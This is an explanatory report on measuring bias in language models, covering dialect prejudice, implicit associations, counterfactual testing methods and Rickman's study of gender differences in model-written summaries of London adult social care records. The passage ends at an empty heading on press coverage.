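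Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, to see what effect post-training had. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the words the models openly linked to African Americans rose from −0.22 to 1.05. For the words they linked to the dialect, it rose only from −1.15 to −1.03, which could be chance. The researchers think this is because developers know about open racism and filter it out or train it away, but nobody was doing this for prejudice against a dialect. They also found that larger models understood the dialect better and were more prejudiced against its speakers.

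The conviction rates show the direction of the prejudice but can't predict its effect in practice, because no court decides a case on one tweet. The finding still matters for social care because a transcript contains the service user's own speech, so the dialect would remain even if the person's race were deleted from the file.

In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar split without using dialect. GPT-4 did well on the usual bias tests. For example, when a question gave too little information to pick out a person, it correctly declined to guess 98% of the time. The researchers also adapted the Implicit Association Test by giving models a list of words and asking them to write one of two group labels beside each. GPT-4 put "white" beside all eight pleasant words and "black" beside all eight unpleasant ones.

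The test gives a score between −1 and 1, where 0 means no bias. The preprint *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example in which a model assigns three of seven wedding words to Julia and six of seven office words to Ben. The score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1, or 0.29. Across eight models, all trained with human feedback, Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. Race produced the strongest effects. Among the health topics, the associations with disability and age were stronger than those with mental illness or body weight, which matters for a service that mostly supports disabled and older people. The models showed no bias against Asian or Hispanic names, and a slight bias in favour of gay people.

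The associations also appeared in decisions, though more weakly. When GPT-4 had to assign Julia and Ben to lead workshops on weddings and management, it tended to give Julia the wedding workshop. Models refused to answer about 20% of such questions but never refused to sort the word lists, presumably because sorting words looks harmless.

There are two reasons to read the word-list scores with caution. The model must choose a label every time, so a mild preference can produce a complete split, just as it does when a program always takes the most likely word. "Black" and "white" also have meanings unrelated to people. The decision tests are less affected by the second problem because they describe people, but they still force the model to rank one person against another, whereas a social worker's software more often describes one family at a time.

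### Newer models

The pattern persists in newer models, with one exception. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word-list test on the fifteen stereotypes that had previously shown consistent bias. They ran each model with and without reasoning, the intermediate steps a model works through before answering.

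| Model family | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning cut the score by more than two-thirds for GPT and Claude but made no significant difference for Gemini or Llama. The Claude result isolates the effect of reasoning better than the GPT result, because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same Claude model but had to compare two different GPT models.

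Apsel and Jones also tried words with no social content. The neutral word "cause", for example, tends to appear near bad things such as damage and illness, while "restore" tends to appear near good ones. Reasoning did not weaken these associations. The learned patterns therefore seem to remain in the model, and they suggest that reasoning may bring in values from post-training that override the social associations. They concede that the models may only have become better at this test while staying biased in other ways.

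Dialect prejudice has also persisted. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets as Hofmann and colleagues. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 to rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. The models rated the African American English versions lower on traits such as intelligence and politeness, and higher on aggression. The gap grew when the models saw both versions side by side, though not consistently across other Llama models.

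When Kondapally and colleagues named the dialect in the question, the bias became worse. This conflicts with the idea that post-training teaches models to behave well once a group is mentioned, but the tasks differed. Hofmann and colleagues asked for words about African Americans in general, while Kondapally and colleagues asked for ratings of a particular tweet labeled with its dialect. A model may have learned to praise a group in the abstract without learning to judge its members' writing fairly.

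All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and their results vary so much that they are a poor guide to any particular product on sale now. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* that a model can also acquire a bias that didn't come from human text when it tries out options and adapts to the results.

### What a summariser adds

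A model that summarises a file can reproduce the slant of the original. It can also add its own through what it leaves out, since a summary must omit most of the file.

Two invented case files are identical except that one is about Mr Hall and the other about Mrs Hall. Both mention two recent falls and a daughter who visits on Sundays, and each summary has room for one more sentence. In this example, the model gives the falls a 55% probability and the daughter 45% for Mr Hall, and the reverse for Mrs Hall. If the program always picks the likelier option, Mr Hall's summary will mention his falls and Mrs Hall's will mention her daughter. Both summaries will be accurate, but Mrs Hall's next assessor won't learn from hers that she may be unsafe at home.

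This is inclusion bias, in which a summary includes different facts depending on the person's group. The ten-point difference could come from training text in which people wrote more about men's injuries and women's families, much as the word vectors placed women's names nearer to family words. Linguistic bias, in which the same facts are described in different words, can arise at the same time if "has fallen twice" becomes "is a little unsteady" for one person but not the other. The gender differences that Rickman found in one model's summaries of London care records are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

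Learned associations have more influence on a model's summaries and drafts when the source contains little information. If a template has a heading for "parental engagement", the model may write a sentence there even if nobody discussed the subject, and the most likely sentence about a mother may be one that workers wrote about other mothers. Models may also change how people sound. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) is about models that turn the dialect into standard English without telling the user. In a case record, this might protect a parent from a reader's prejudice, but it would also attribute words to the parent that they didn't say.

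A summary can also remove a slant. If post-training has made neutral wording more likely, the model may turn "Mum claims she missed the bus" into "Mum missed the bus". The same mechanism can add or remove bias, so a given model has to be tested to find out which it does more.

### When models learn from their own notes

Once a worker approves a model's draft, it goes into the same file as notes that people typed. If a supplier later trains a new model on those files, it learns partly from the old model's output, and any difference that widened during word selection becomes part of the frequencies the new model is trained to match.

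This could build up if models are trained on other models' drafts. Using the earlier numbers, if workers use a loaded phrase in 60% of comparable notes, a model trained on those notes and drafting at a temperature of 0.5 would use it in 69% of its drafts. A second model trained only on those drafts would use it in about 84% of its own at the same temperature, and a third trained only on the second's drafts would use it in 96%. Including human notes in the training text limits the increase. If half of the training text in each round is still human writing at 60%, the phrase's share of the training text levels off at 75%, although 90% of the drafts then contain it.

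The loop can also make a phrase rarer. A phrase that starts at 30% falls to about 16% and then 3%, so a prejudiced wording that most workers avoid would soon disappear, along with any unusual but important detail that few notes mention. At a temperature of 1, the frequencies would stay roughly constant. Workers who correct the drafts would also bring them closer to their own wording, which could be better or worse.

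One experiment shows that model-made training data can change a model's bias, in this case by reducing it. Kondapally and colleagues took a model's ratings of the standard English tweets and trained it to give the same ratings to the African American English versions. For Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced bias on several traits, including intelligence and politeness, when the model rated tweets one at a time. The improvement was less reliable when the model compared tweets side by side. However, the researchers chose this data to make the ratings equal, and a supplier that trained a model on whatever was in the files would not have that safeguard.

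In social care, the training loop, in which models learn from notes that earlier models drafted, is still only a prediction. To observe it, researchers would need successive models trained on one agency's records and a way to tell which notes a model had drafted.

A quicker loop needs no further training. Social workers already paste old phrases into new documents, and a summarising tool reads whatever is in the file, including its own earlier summaries. In the missed clinic appointment example, the phrase "history of non-engagement" is now in the mother's record, so the next summary can repeat it even if no one mentions the bus again.

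## How is bias in generated text measured?

A language model can add a slant to a case record, repeat one that was already there, or remove it. Researchers find out which it does most by comparing what it writes about different groups across hundreds or thousands of texts, because a handful of summaries is too few to tell. The results depend heavily on what they ask the model to write and what they count in its output.

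### Scoring continuations

An early method was to start a sentence about a group and score how the model finished it. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, wrote ten openings such as "XYZ worked as" and "XYZ was known for", and replaced XYZ with a man, a woman, or a Black, white, gay or straight person. GPT-2, an OpenAI model of the time, completed the "worked as" opening by describing the man as a car salesman at Wal-Mart and the woman as a prostitute.

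The researchers needed a program to score thousands of continuations. Sentiment analysis programs rate emotional tone, and two popular ones rated a sentence about working as a pimp for 15 years as neutral. Sheng and colleagues therefore introduced "regard", which measures how well or badly a sentence makes the reader think of the person in it. For example, "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" has negative sentiment but positive regard. When people rated 302 continuations for both, the correlation between the two ratings was 0.95 in sentences about reputation and 0.70 in sentences about jobs.

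Text generated by GPT-2 showed lower regard for women than for men when the prompt was about jobs, but lower regard for men when it was about reputation. A single score for "gender bias" would have hidden this difference. The scoring program was also rough, since it was trained on only 212 sentences and was right about 79% of the time on a test set of 30. The larger problem for social care is that social workers don't ask models to complete prompts like "The woman worked as". Such a prompt contains almost no facts, whereas a case file limits what a faithful summary can say.

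Researchers have studied some types of bias much more than others. In the survey by Gupta and colleagues, 48% of the work on particular types of bias concerned gender, 5% disability and 4% age, although adult social care mostly serves disabled and older people.

### The counterfactual test

In a counterfactual test, a researcher copies a text, changing only a group marker such as gender, and gives both versions to the model. A consistent difference between the outputs across many pairs suggests that the model is reacting to the marker.

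Skipping the copying and comparing summaries of real texts about men with summaries of real texts about women can give very misleading results, as Steen and Markert (2023) showed in *Bias in News Summarization*. They built a deliberately sexist summariser that chose the sentences with the most male words from sports stories and those with the most female words from family stories. They also built one that chose sentences at random and so couldn't favour either gender. They scored both with a common measure of how far the split between male and female words across all the summaries is from half and half, where 0 means no bias. On one collection of news articles, the sexist program scored 0.02 and the random one 0.15. The articles mentioned men far more often, and the random program reproduced that imbalance. The sexist program happened to offset it by choosing the sentences with the most female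 words from the family stories.

The formal definition behind the test comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. They call a decision fair to an individual if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group:

$$P\big(\hat{Y}_{a}(U)=y \mid x,a\big)=P\big(\hat{Y}_{a'}(U)=y \mid x,a\big)$$

Here $a$ is the person's actual gender, or another protected attribute such as race, and $a'$ is a different one. Everything else we can observe about the person is $x$, the relevant background factors we can't observe are $U$, and the model's output is $\hat{Y}$. The subscript on $\hat{Y}$ is the gender we suppose the person has. The left side is the probability of a particular output $y$ for the person as they are, and the right side is its probability if their gender had been different. A model is counterfactually fair if the two sides are equal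 for every possible output and every alternative gender. Because the formula compares probabilities, a model that words its summaries differently on each run can still be counterfactually fair.

In one example from Kusner and colleagues, an insurer charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers tend to buy them. People of a certain race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. The insurer never looks at race, yet its prices are unfair by this definition, because drivers of that race would have bought fewer red cars and paid less if they had been another race.

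Swapping a word is a narrower test than the formula, which also changes whatever the attribute causes. Women often outlive their husbands, so a widow who lives alone might not have lived alone if she had been a man. Changing "Mrs" to "Mr" leaves "lives alone" in the note. If more women than men live alone, and a model understates the needs of everyone who does, the swap will not detect the unequal effect on women.

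### What to compare in two summaries

Two insurance premiums are easy to compare because each is a single number, but two summaries of the same note can differ in dozens of ways, most of them trivial. For this reason, Rickman (2025) compared features of the text instead of looking for identical outputs when applying the definition to care records in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*.

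Suppose two versions of a note describe an 81-year-old who has diabetes, gets confused at night and cannot get out of the bath alone. A model produces these summaries:

- "Mr Ahmed has diabetes, is confused at night and cannot get out of the bath alone."
- "Mrs Ahmed has diabetes and needs some help with bathing."

Mrs Ahmed's summary omits the confusion and softens "cannot" to "needs some help". Either change would show bias if the model regularly made it for women but not for men. The omission would be inclusion bias, and the softer wording would be linguistic bias. Steen and Markert introduced the term "inclusion bias" for bias in which people a news summary mentions, and Rickman extended it to topics.

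Sentiment scores are quick to produce but hard to interpret. Mrs Ahmed's summary has the more cheerful tone, but it is also the one more likely to leave her without a care package. The scoring tools can also be biased. Rickman first ran three of them on the original notes and their gender-swapped copies, which described identical needs, and dropped one because its scores differed significantly by gender. The other two, one of which was a version of Regard, gave summary scores that were barely correlated (0.09). Longer summaries scored as more positive on one and more negative on the other. Neither tool had been designed for care records, where a grim sentence about a fall may be exactly what the reader needs.

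Counting themes is closer to what matters in care. The researcher lists words for a subject such as mental health and counts how often they appear in the men's and women's summaries. This would detect that confusion had been left out if "confused" were on the list, but it can miss differences that cancel out. One older model in Rickman's study used similar numbers of mental health words for both sexes, but used "emotional" more for women and "anxious" more for men.

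Counting every word requires no preset word list and can reveal differences that nobody predicted, such as more frequent use of "cannot" for men. But counting ignores context, so it doesn't distinguish "confused" from "no longer confused".

Steen and Markert suggest a broader check. They remove names and gendered pronouns, then test whether each summary resembles others about the same gender more than those about the other gender. This can detect any consistent difference, but the score does not show what the difference is or whether it harms anyone.

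People can also judge the summaries and recognise that "needs some help" is weaker than "cannot". They are slow, and they may be prejudiced too, so Sheng and colleagues hid the group from their raters by putting "XYZ" back into each sentence. Using a language model as the judge is cheaper but less dependable. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two models the same evaluation task in two equivalent wordings and found that the change of wording reversed the preferred answer in 5 of 20 cases.

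### Differences that arise by chance

Models often change their answers when a question is reworded, and these changes can be mistaken for bias. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they kept the gender the same and reworded a sentence instead, the model changed 14.1% of its answers. The difference was too small to rule out chance.

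They then reanalysed an earlier study that had found models sensitive to gender and writing style in medical cases. When the effects of changing these were compared with those of harmless rewording, only 5 of 120 tests showed a significant difference. At the usual 5% threshold, about six would be significant by chance even if there were no effects.

These findings cast doubt on many published tests that lack such a baseline, but they don't show that models are unbiased. The flip rate, which is the share of answers that change, ignores the direction of the changes. Suppose a gender swap and a rewording each change 15 decisions in 100. If the rewording changes them in both directions but the gender swap's changes nearly always give women less care, the model is biased even though the flip rates are equal. When Yang and colleagues tested for direction, they found clear gender bias in how a model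 guessed people's occupations from their biographies. Flip rates also miss smaller shifts. If a model's probability of recommending a service falls from 95% to 85%, its answer stays the same.

Other recent studies use different baselines. *Instability Floors* (2026) recommends reporting each flip rate beside how often the model's answer changes when the same prompt is repeated. Even at temperature zero, where a model should always choose the most likely word, one commercially hosted model's answers still changed about 2% of the time. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) compares each name swap with 20 random word substitutions. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) uses two names for each group, so that an unusual response to one name isn't mistaken for a response to the group.

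Comparing many words creates another problem, because some will differ by chance. Suppose a researcher compares how often 1,000 words appear in men's and women's summaries from a model with no gender bias at all. Testing each word at the 5% level would produce about 50 false positives, and the researcher could easily pick out a dozen that seem to form a pattern.

The Benjamini-Hochberg correction limits the share of false alarms among the reported results. Each word has a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if there were no bias. The researcher ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

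$$p_{(k)}\le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

where $k$ is its rank, $m$ is the number of tests and $q$ is the acceptable share of false alarms. Every word up to that rank then counts as significant. With 1,000 words and a $q$ of 5%, the limit is 0.00005 for the first word and 0.001 for the twentieth. If the twentieth is the last to pass, the researcher reports 20 words and can expect about one of them to be a false alarm.

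Rickman used this correction and also required each word to pass a second test that accounted for which document it came from. Stricter rules miss more real differences, as Rickman acknowledges in an earlier working paper (2025). One older model used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men, a difference that was not significant even before correction. But if a manager reads in a summary that a woman makes unwise decisions about her care, that description could affect her even if the pattern is not statistically significant.

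### Fairness measures for predictions

Some tools produce a prediction rather than a summary, such as whether a family needs an urgent visit. Their outputs are easier to compare, and two common measures do so without swapping anything. Statistical parity requires the tool to flag the same share of each group. Equality of opportunity requires it to flag the same share of those in each group who really need a visit. In symbols, if $\hat{Y}=1$ means flagged, $Y=1$ means in need, and $A$ is 0 or 1 depending on the group, they are

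$$P(\hat{Y}=1\mid A=0)=P(\hat{Y}=1\mid A=1)$$

and

$$P(\hat{Y}=1\mid A=0,Y=1)=P(\hat{Y}=1\mid A=1,Y=1)$$

The following invented results satisfy statistical parity but not equality of opportunity.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All families | 100 | 100 |
| Families in need of a visit | 40 | 20 |
| Families flagged | 30 | 30 |
| Families in need and flagged | 28 | 18 |
| Share of all families flagged | 30% | 30% |
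| Share of families in need flagged | 70% | 90% |

The tool misses 12 families in need in group A and two in group B, and it prompts needless visits to two families in group A and 12 in group B. A perfect tool would flag 40 families in group A and 20 in group B. This would satisfy equality of opportunity but break statistical parity, which requires mistakes when the groups differ in need.

Equality of opportunity also has a weakness, because measuring it requires knowing who was really in need. Kusner and colleagues give the example of crime predictions based on arrest records. If police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, their residents will have more arrests even if they commit no more crime, and a tool can satisfy equality of opportunity while reproducing that pattern. Child protection has a similar problem, because the agency's list of confirmed cases comes from the same workers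 whose judgment may be biased.

Steen and Markert apply the same distinction to summaries. They require only that people who are equally prominent in the source have the same chance of being included. A summariser doesn't have to mention men and women equally often, since that would misrepresent an unbalanced source.

### How much depends on the test

A model may behave differently when a prompt resembles a bias test. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, asked six openly available models to choose pronouns for people with traits such as long hair or a moustache. Some prompts mentioned gender or used instructions like those in standard tests. For most models, these changes shifted about half the probability from one pronoun to another. Test-like prompts made "they" more likely and "he" less likely. Making the models pick an answer also tended to exaggerate the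 bias compared with reading their probabilities directly. Small changes to prompts from earlier studies often shifted or reversed the reported bias.

Questionnaires designed for people have similar problems. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) gave models standard questionnaires on sexism and racism and then reversed the order of the answer options. Llama 3.1 8B gave consistent answers to only 28% of the racism items. The models tested were small, and the study still rated the questionnaires moderately reliable overall.

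Some of this instability is ordinary randomness. *BiAxisBias* (2026) found that models changed their answer at least once in 10.5% of cases when a question was worded in three equivalent ways, and in 6.25% of cases when the same wording was repeated three times. The study tested only eight models, so the gap may not hold for others. Some results are fairly stable. *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026) had models rate 34 regional identities for warmth and competence in Chinese and then in English. The two sets of rankings correlated at 0.75 or higher for every model.

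Even a stable score may not predict how a model behaves in use. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) compared Caliskan and colleagues' word-vector measure with bias in programs built on such vectors, and found that the two rose together only in very restricted settings. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) argued that this comparison was unfair because the two measures covered different biases. When it used matching words for both, it found moderate to high correlations in working out whom a pronoun refers to, but little or none in detecting hate speech. Matching can also make a measure look more predictive than it is. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), a strong correlation disappeared when the researchers measured the two kinds of bias on different datasets.

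In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) compared how seven instruction-following models performed on abstract "trick tests" of job stereotypes and on three realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary product users and exercises for English learners. The trick tests were no better than chance at identifying the model that was least biased in the realistic tasks. The results of the realistic tasks mostly didn't match one another either, so a model that writes even-handed bedtime stories may still write slanted care summaries. A council would need to test the model on notes like its own.

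Newer models also reproduce stereotypes that have little effect on their decisions. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) had eight models guess people's social status from Chilean surnames. Seven of them clearly linked elite surnames to high status. The models then scored candidates for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid. The candidates differed only in surname, which made almost no difference to their scores.

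Abdullah X also used equivalence tests, which are useful for supporting a claim of no bias. A non-significant result may only mean that a study was too small. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out any effect larger than a limit set in advance, here a tenth of a standard deviation. Five of the eight models passed. Across the models, the correlation between the strength of the association and its effect on decisions was 0.20, but eight models are too few to estimate it well.

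Bai and colleagues, by contrast, found that associations carried over into decisions, though more weakly. The tasks may explain the difference, because the Chilean candidates came with relevant evidence for the model to score, while Julia and Ben had little more than their names. That would fit the earlier point that learned associations matter most when a file contains little information.

### What a difference means

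Measuring a difference also doesn't establish what harm it does, a question that Blodgett and colleagues press. In their review, 16% of the papers gave a vague motive or none, and 32% showed no apparent ethical concern, often focusing on the system's performance instead. They want researchers to study the lives of the people affected as well as the output.

Work on summaries has partly answered this objection. Steen and Markert name a possible harm of inclusion bias, that some people become less visible, but acknowledge that a difference between summaries need not harm anyone. Rickman explains the potential harm clearly, arguing that understating women's health needs could lead to them receiving fewer services, but the study measured the summaries, not the care people received.

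A deeper objection is that swapping a word doesn't change what race or gender means in someone's life. In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) consider Nora, a Latina applicant rejected by a university. Asking whether it would have admitted her if she had not been Latina means imagining the same person with a different race and everything else unchanged. If race is partly a product of history and power, it has helped shape her schooling, her neighbourhood and how people treat her, so it isn't clear who this other Nora would be. Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that the test treats race as a detachable physical trait, a view they consider scientifically outdated.

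Kusner and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that an experimenter can change how others perceive a person's race even if nobody can change the race itself. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that we still have to say what race is before we can say what it means to perceive it. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) defends the approach because it makes such assumptions explicit, and Kasirzadeh and Smart likewise end with a list of questions for researchers to answer before using counterfactuals.

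The objection is strongest against the claim that a model which passes the test treats racial groups fairly. A model could ignore the word "Black" in a file and still react to the parent's dialect, address or long history of investigations, which the swap leaves unchanged. The objection is weaker against the narrower finding that a model writes something different when "Mr" becomes "Mrs", because the edit is a definite change to the text, whatever gender is.

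A model should sometimes respond to gender. A doctor, for instance, may rightly consider prostate cancer in a man and not in a woman. Yang and colleagues stress that their method measures only whether a model is sensitive to an attribute, and that someone else has to judge whether it should be. Rickman removed notes that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts, for example in a history of mastectomy, because a gender-swapped copy would not have described a comparable situation. This made the remaining comparisons fairer, but the test cannot show how a model summarises the file of a woman abused by her husband.

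## Do models describe men and women with the same care needs differently?

Sam Rickman gave four language models the same care notes twice, once about a man and once about a woman, and compared the summaries. Google's Gemma mentioned health problems more often for men and described their disabilities more bluntly. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any measure. LSE, where Rickman works, calls this the first study to measure gender bias in model-written summaries of real care records.

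### From 3,046 records to 617 pairs

The notes came from one London council's adult social care system, which held free-text records that social workers had written about 3,046 older people between 2010 and 2020. Rickman used the answers to one question in the care needs assessment, which asks for a "pen portrait" of the person's needs. Of these portraits, 2,030 were at least 200 words long. Rickman then removed near-duplicates and portraits that would have described a different situation if the person's gender were changed. Portraits of more than 500 words were also removed because they overloaded the computer's memory.

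Rickman used Llama 3 to prepare the remaining texts. He first told it to reproduce each portrait exactly, which it did apart from correcting spelling and punctuation. He then had it rewrite the clean copy with the gender changed. In one example, "Mrs Smith is an 87 year old, white British woman" became "Mr Smith is an 87 year old, white British man". Rickman checked the results with a separate program and threw out any pair whose sentences or word counts didn't match, ignoring gendered words such as "woman". This left 617 pairs, 361 of them originally about women and 256 about men. The people described had an average age of 82.5, and 69% were white British.

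Two of the models, Meta's BART and Google's T5, date from 2019. Rickman used them as benchmarks because earlier research had found gender bias in both. The other two, Gemma (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion), came out in 2024. Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts. Both 2024 models are small by current standards. Confidentiality rules prevented Rickman from using more powerful computers in the cloud.

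Each model summarised every text six times, once with no length limit and once each with a limit of 50, 75, 100, 150 and 300 tokens. Two genders, four models and six length settings give 48 summaries for each of the 617 people, or 29,616 in total. These form 14,808 male-female pairs, 3,702 from each model.

### What Gemma wrote

Rickman counted words in the summaries, both singly and by theme. These are some of the counts for Gemma, with percentages worked out from them:

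| Term | Women's summaries | Men's summaries | Men compared with women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 | +4.7% |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 | +8.1% |
| Physical appearance terms | 1,832 | 2,014 | +9.9% |
| "require" | 1,498 | 1,845 | +23% |
| "able" | 689 | 848 | +23% |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 | +35% |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 | +59% |
| "despite" | 753 | 478 | −37% |
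| "text" | 5,042 | 2,726 | −46% |

The theme gaps were small. Every five or six summaries of men contained about one extra physical health term, and every 14 contained about one extra mental health term. Some single words had much larger relative gaps, but those words were rarer. For example, Gemma used "complex" 4.5 times per hundred summaries of men and 2.8 times per hundred of women.

"Unable" is an important word in an English care assessment, because the eligibility rules ask what an adult is unable to do. Yet Gemma also used "able" more for men. A possible explanation is that it more often stated outright what a man could or couldn't do, while it wrote of a woman that dementia affected her "ability" to do things. "Ability" and "needs" were both significantly more common in the women's summaries. Rickman likewise concludes that Gemma described men's disabilities more directly. (The paper's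 discussion also lists "status" as a word used more for men, but its own table shows 134 uses for women and 64 for men.)

One of the largest differences was that Gemma often opened a woman's summary by describing the document, as in "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs", while a man's would begin "Mr Smith has care needs". Of the 34 words that differed significantly, 22 were more common for women, and about half of those were words for talking about a document, such as "describe", "mention" and "conclude". Describing the document takes up space in a short summary. For one man who went into hospital after a fall, Gemma listed "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19". For the woman with the same history, it described a "healthcare journey" and "subsequent health complications".

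In another pair, Gemma described an 84-year-old man living alone as having "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". It described the woman, "despite her limitations", as "independent and able to maintain her personal care". A manager deciding whom to visit first would probably choose the man.

Rickman picked these pairs to illustrate the pattern, so they don't show how often such large differences occur. Some other published examples are less worrying. In one, Gemma described a man as "a disabled individual" and his female counterpart as "a wheelchair user". The second description is arguably more informative.

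Gemma wrote more negatively about men than about women on both sentiment measures. SiEBERT labels each sentence positive or negative, and the share of positive sentences was about four percentage points higher for women. The gap on Regard was less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Although the two measures barely correlate, their agreement about Gemma is some evidence of a real difference.

The negative tone may even have helped the men, since councils allocate care by need.

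### What Llama 3 wrote

Llama 3 did not use any word significantly more often in its summaries of one gender than the other. Its largest gap in any theme was 1.3%, for subjective words such as "dirty" and "rude", which it used more for women. It used 13,696 physical health terms for women and 13,618 for men, nearly as many as Gemma, so leaving out health does not explain its lack of bias.

These counts are large enough to rule out a big difference in how often Llama 3 mentioned physical health for men and women. A rough calculation that treats every mention as independent gives a 95% confidence interval from about 3% fewer mentions for men to 2% more. Gemma's gap of 4.7% lies outside that range. But even a large difference in Llama 3's use of rare words could have gone undetected.

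In an earlier working paper, Rickman also tested whether the sentiment results depended on a few unusual files. Rickman drew 1,000 new samples of 617 files from the original set, allowing files to repeat within a sample, and reran the analysis on each. Gemma's gender difference was significant in all 1,000 samples on one measure and in 962 on the other. Llama 3's was significant in 40 and 32, about what chance alone would produce.

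### Omission rather than invention

When a man's summary mentions dementia and the matching woman's doesn't, the model may have left the diagnosis out of hers or made it up for his. To find out which, Rickman searched every summary for 54 medical terms and checked whether each one found was also in the original note. These 1,599,264 checks turned up 18 invented diagnoses across all four models, 11 for women and seven for men.

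Gemma used 674 more physical health terms for men than for women, and this must be mainly because it left facts out of the women's summaries that it kept in the men's. Eighteen invented details can't explain the gap, especially as most of these details were about women.

The figure of 1.6 million makes invented diagnoses look rarer than they were, because most of the checks were easy to pass. A summary of a note about arthritis is unlikely to mention schizophrenia. A more useful figure is one invented diagnosis for roughly every 1,600 summaries, which is still very low. But the search covered only diagnoses, so it would have missed an unfounded claim that a woman was "independent".

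The study shows that Gemma left out more about women than about men with the same needs. Every summary leaves things out, and the study doesn't establish how much a good one would have kept.

### What the older models did differently

BART and T5 showed fewer differences than Gemma, with less of a pattern. Twenty-one words differed significantly by gender in BART's summaries and only two in T5's. Some of BART's differences were the opposite of Gemma's. BART used forms of "disable" 18 times for women and never for men, whereas Gemma used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women.

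The older models' summaries tended to include different facts for men and women, while Gemma's more often put the same facts in different words. BART summarised male and female versions of a note about a person with dementia and a history of falls. The man's summary said that he had made new friends, enjoyed singing and had visitors from the army. The woman's mentioned her need for help with basic care and her risk of wandering, which gives more reason to provide support. In another pair, T5's summary of the man included "He is fine", while its summary of the woman included "She was dishevelled".

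Gender differences in overall tone were borderline for BART and T5 under some statistical methods and disappeared under others. Gemma, which is five years newer than these two benchmark models, was more consistently biased, with differences that persisted under every method.

Gaps in rare words need particular caution. Since each model summarised every text six times, 18 uses of "disabled" could come from as few as three people's files. LSE's press release nevertheless listed "disabled" first among the words that Gemma used more for men. The gaps in "unable" and "require" are better evidence because they are based on hundreds of uses.

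### How well the findings hold up

The models wrote at their default temperature, so any single pair, including those quoted here, might differ by chance. Rickman ran every text six times, but with a different length limit each time, so the runs don't directly measure how much the word counts vary when nothing else changes. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of how models prioritise emergency patients, directly measures the variation between repeat runs. It also tests changing a patient's gender while keeping the first name, which separates the effect of gender from the effect of the name.

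The significance tests for the themes may also overstate how certain the differences are. They treat each mention of a health problem as independent, but a summary that opens with "The text describes" may leave out several at once. The tests on single words were stricter because they also accounted for the source document.

Llama 3 prepared the texts on which Rickman then tested it. This could have helped it in two ways, though that is an inference and not a finding. It may summarise text in its own phrasing more consistently than other text. Also, if it changed more than the gender when rewriting a portrait, the matching check would have removed that pair, so the study may have lost some of the portraits in which gender most affected Llama 3's wording. Repeating the gender swap with a different program would show whether either effect mattered. Neither easily explains Gemma's bias, because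 both versions of each note used the health terms equally often.

Other research gives mixed support for the contrast between the two models. Rickman cites a 2025 study by Shan and colleagues in which Llama 3 also did better than Gemma on gender-swap tests, but mentions work that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it wrote summaries based on Wikipedia.

Rickman also repeated the analysis on about 400 invented case notes written by language models. The real records are confidential, so the invented notes are public instead, along with the code. Gemma's output again included significantly more mentions of physical and mental health for men, and Llama 3's output again showed no significant differences. The result is therefore less likely to be a quirk of one council's files, although the researcher, the method and the models were the same.

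These texts were no longer than 500 words, but a real file can cover decades. Rickman sees no compelling reason why longer notes would change the gendered language, but a model summarising a long file has to leave out far more. If it omits different details for men and women, the gap could grow. However, changing the length limit on the summaries did not significantly change the gender gap in sentiment.

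The study covers one council, one age group and one kind of note, and it leaves out notes that mention domestic violence. Accounting for each person's ethnicity, as recorded by the council, barely changed the sentiment results, but Rickman didn't swap ethnicities to see how the models would respond.

Rickman also did not observe any care decisions, so the study does not show whether workers act on such differences. Rickman does think it would be "optimistic" to expect a later visit to undo a misleading first impression completely.

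The cause of Gemma's bias is also unknown. *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, a 2026 article, suggests that the bias reflects choices made in training that one model. That is plausible, since Llama 3 did the same task without a measurable gap, but Rickman didn't examine how either company trained its model.

### Press coverage and Google's response

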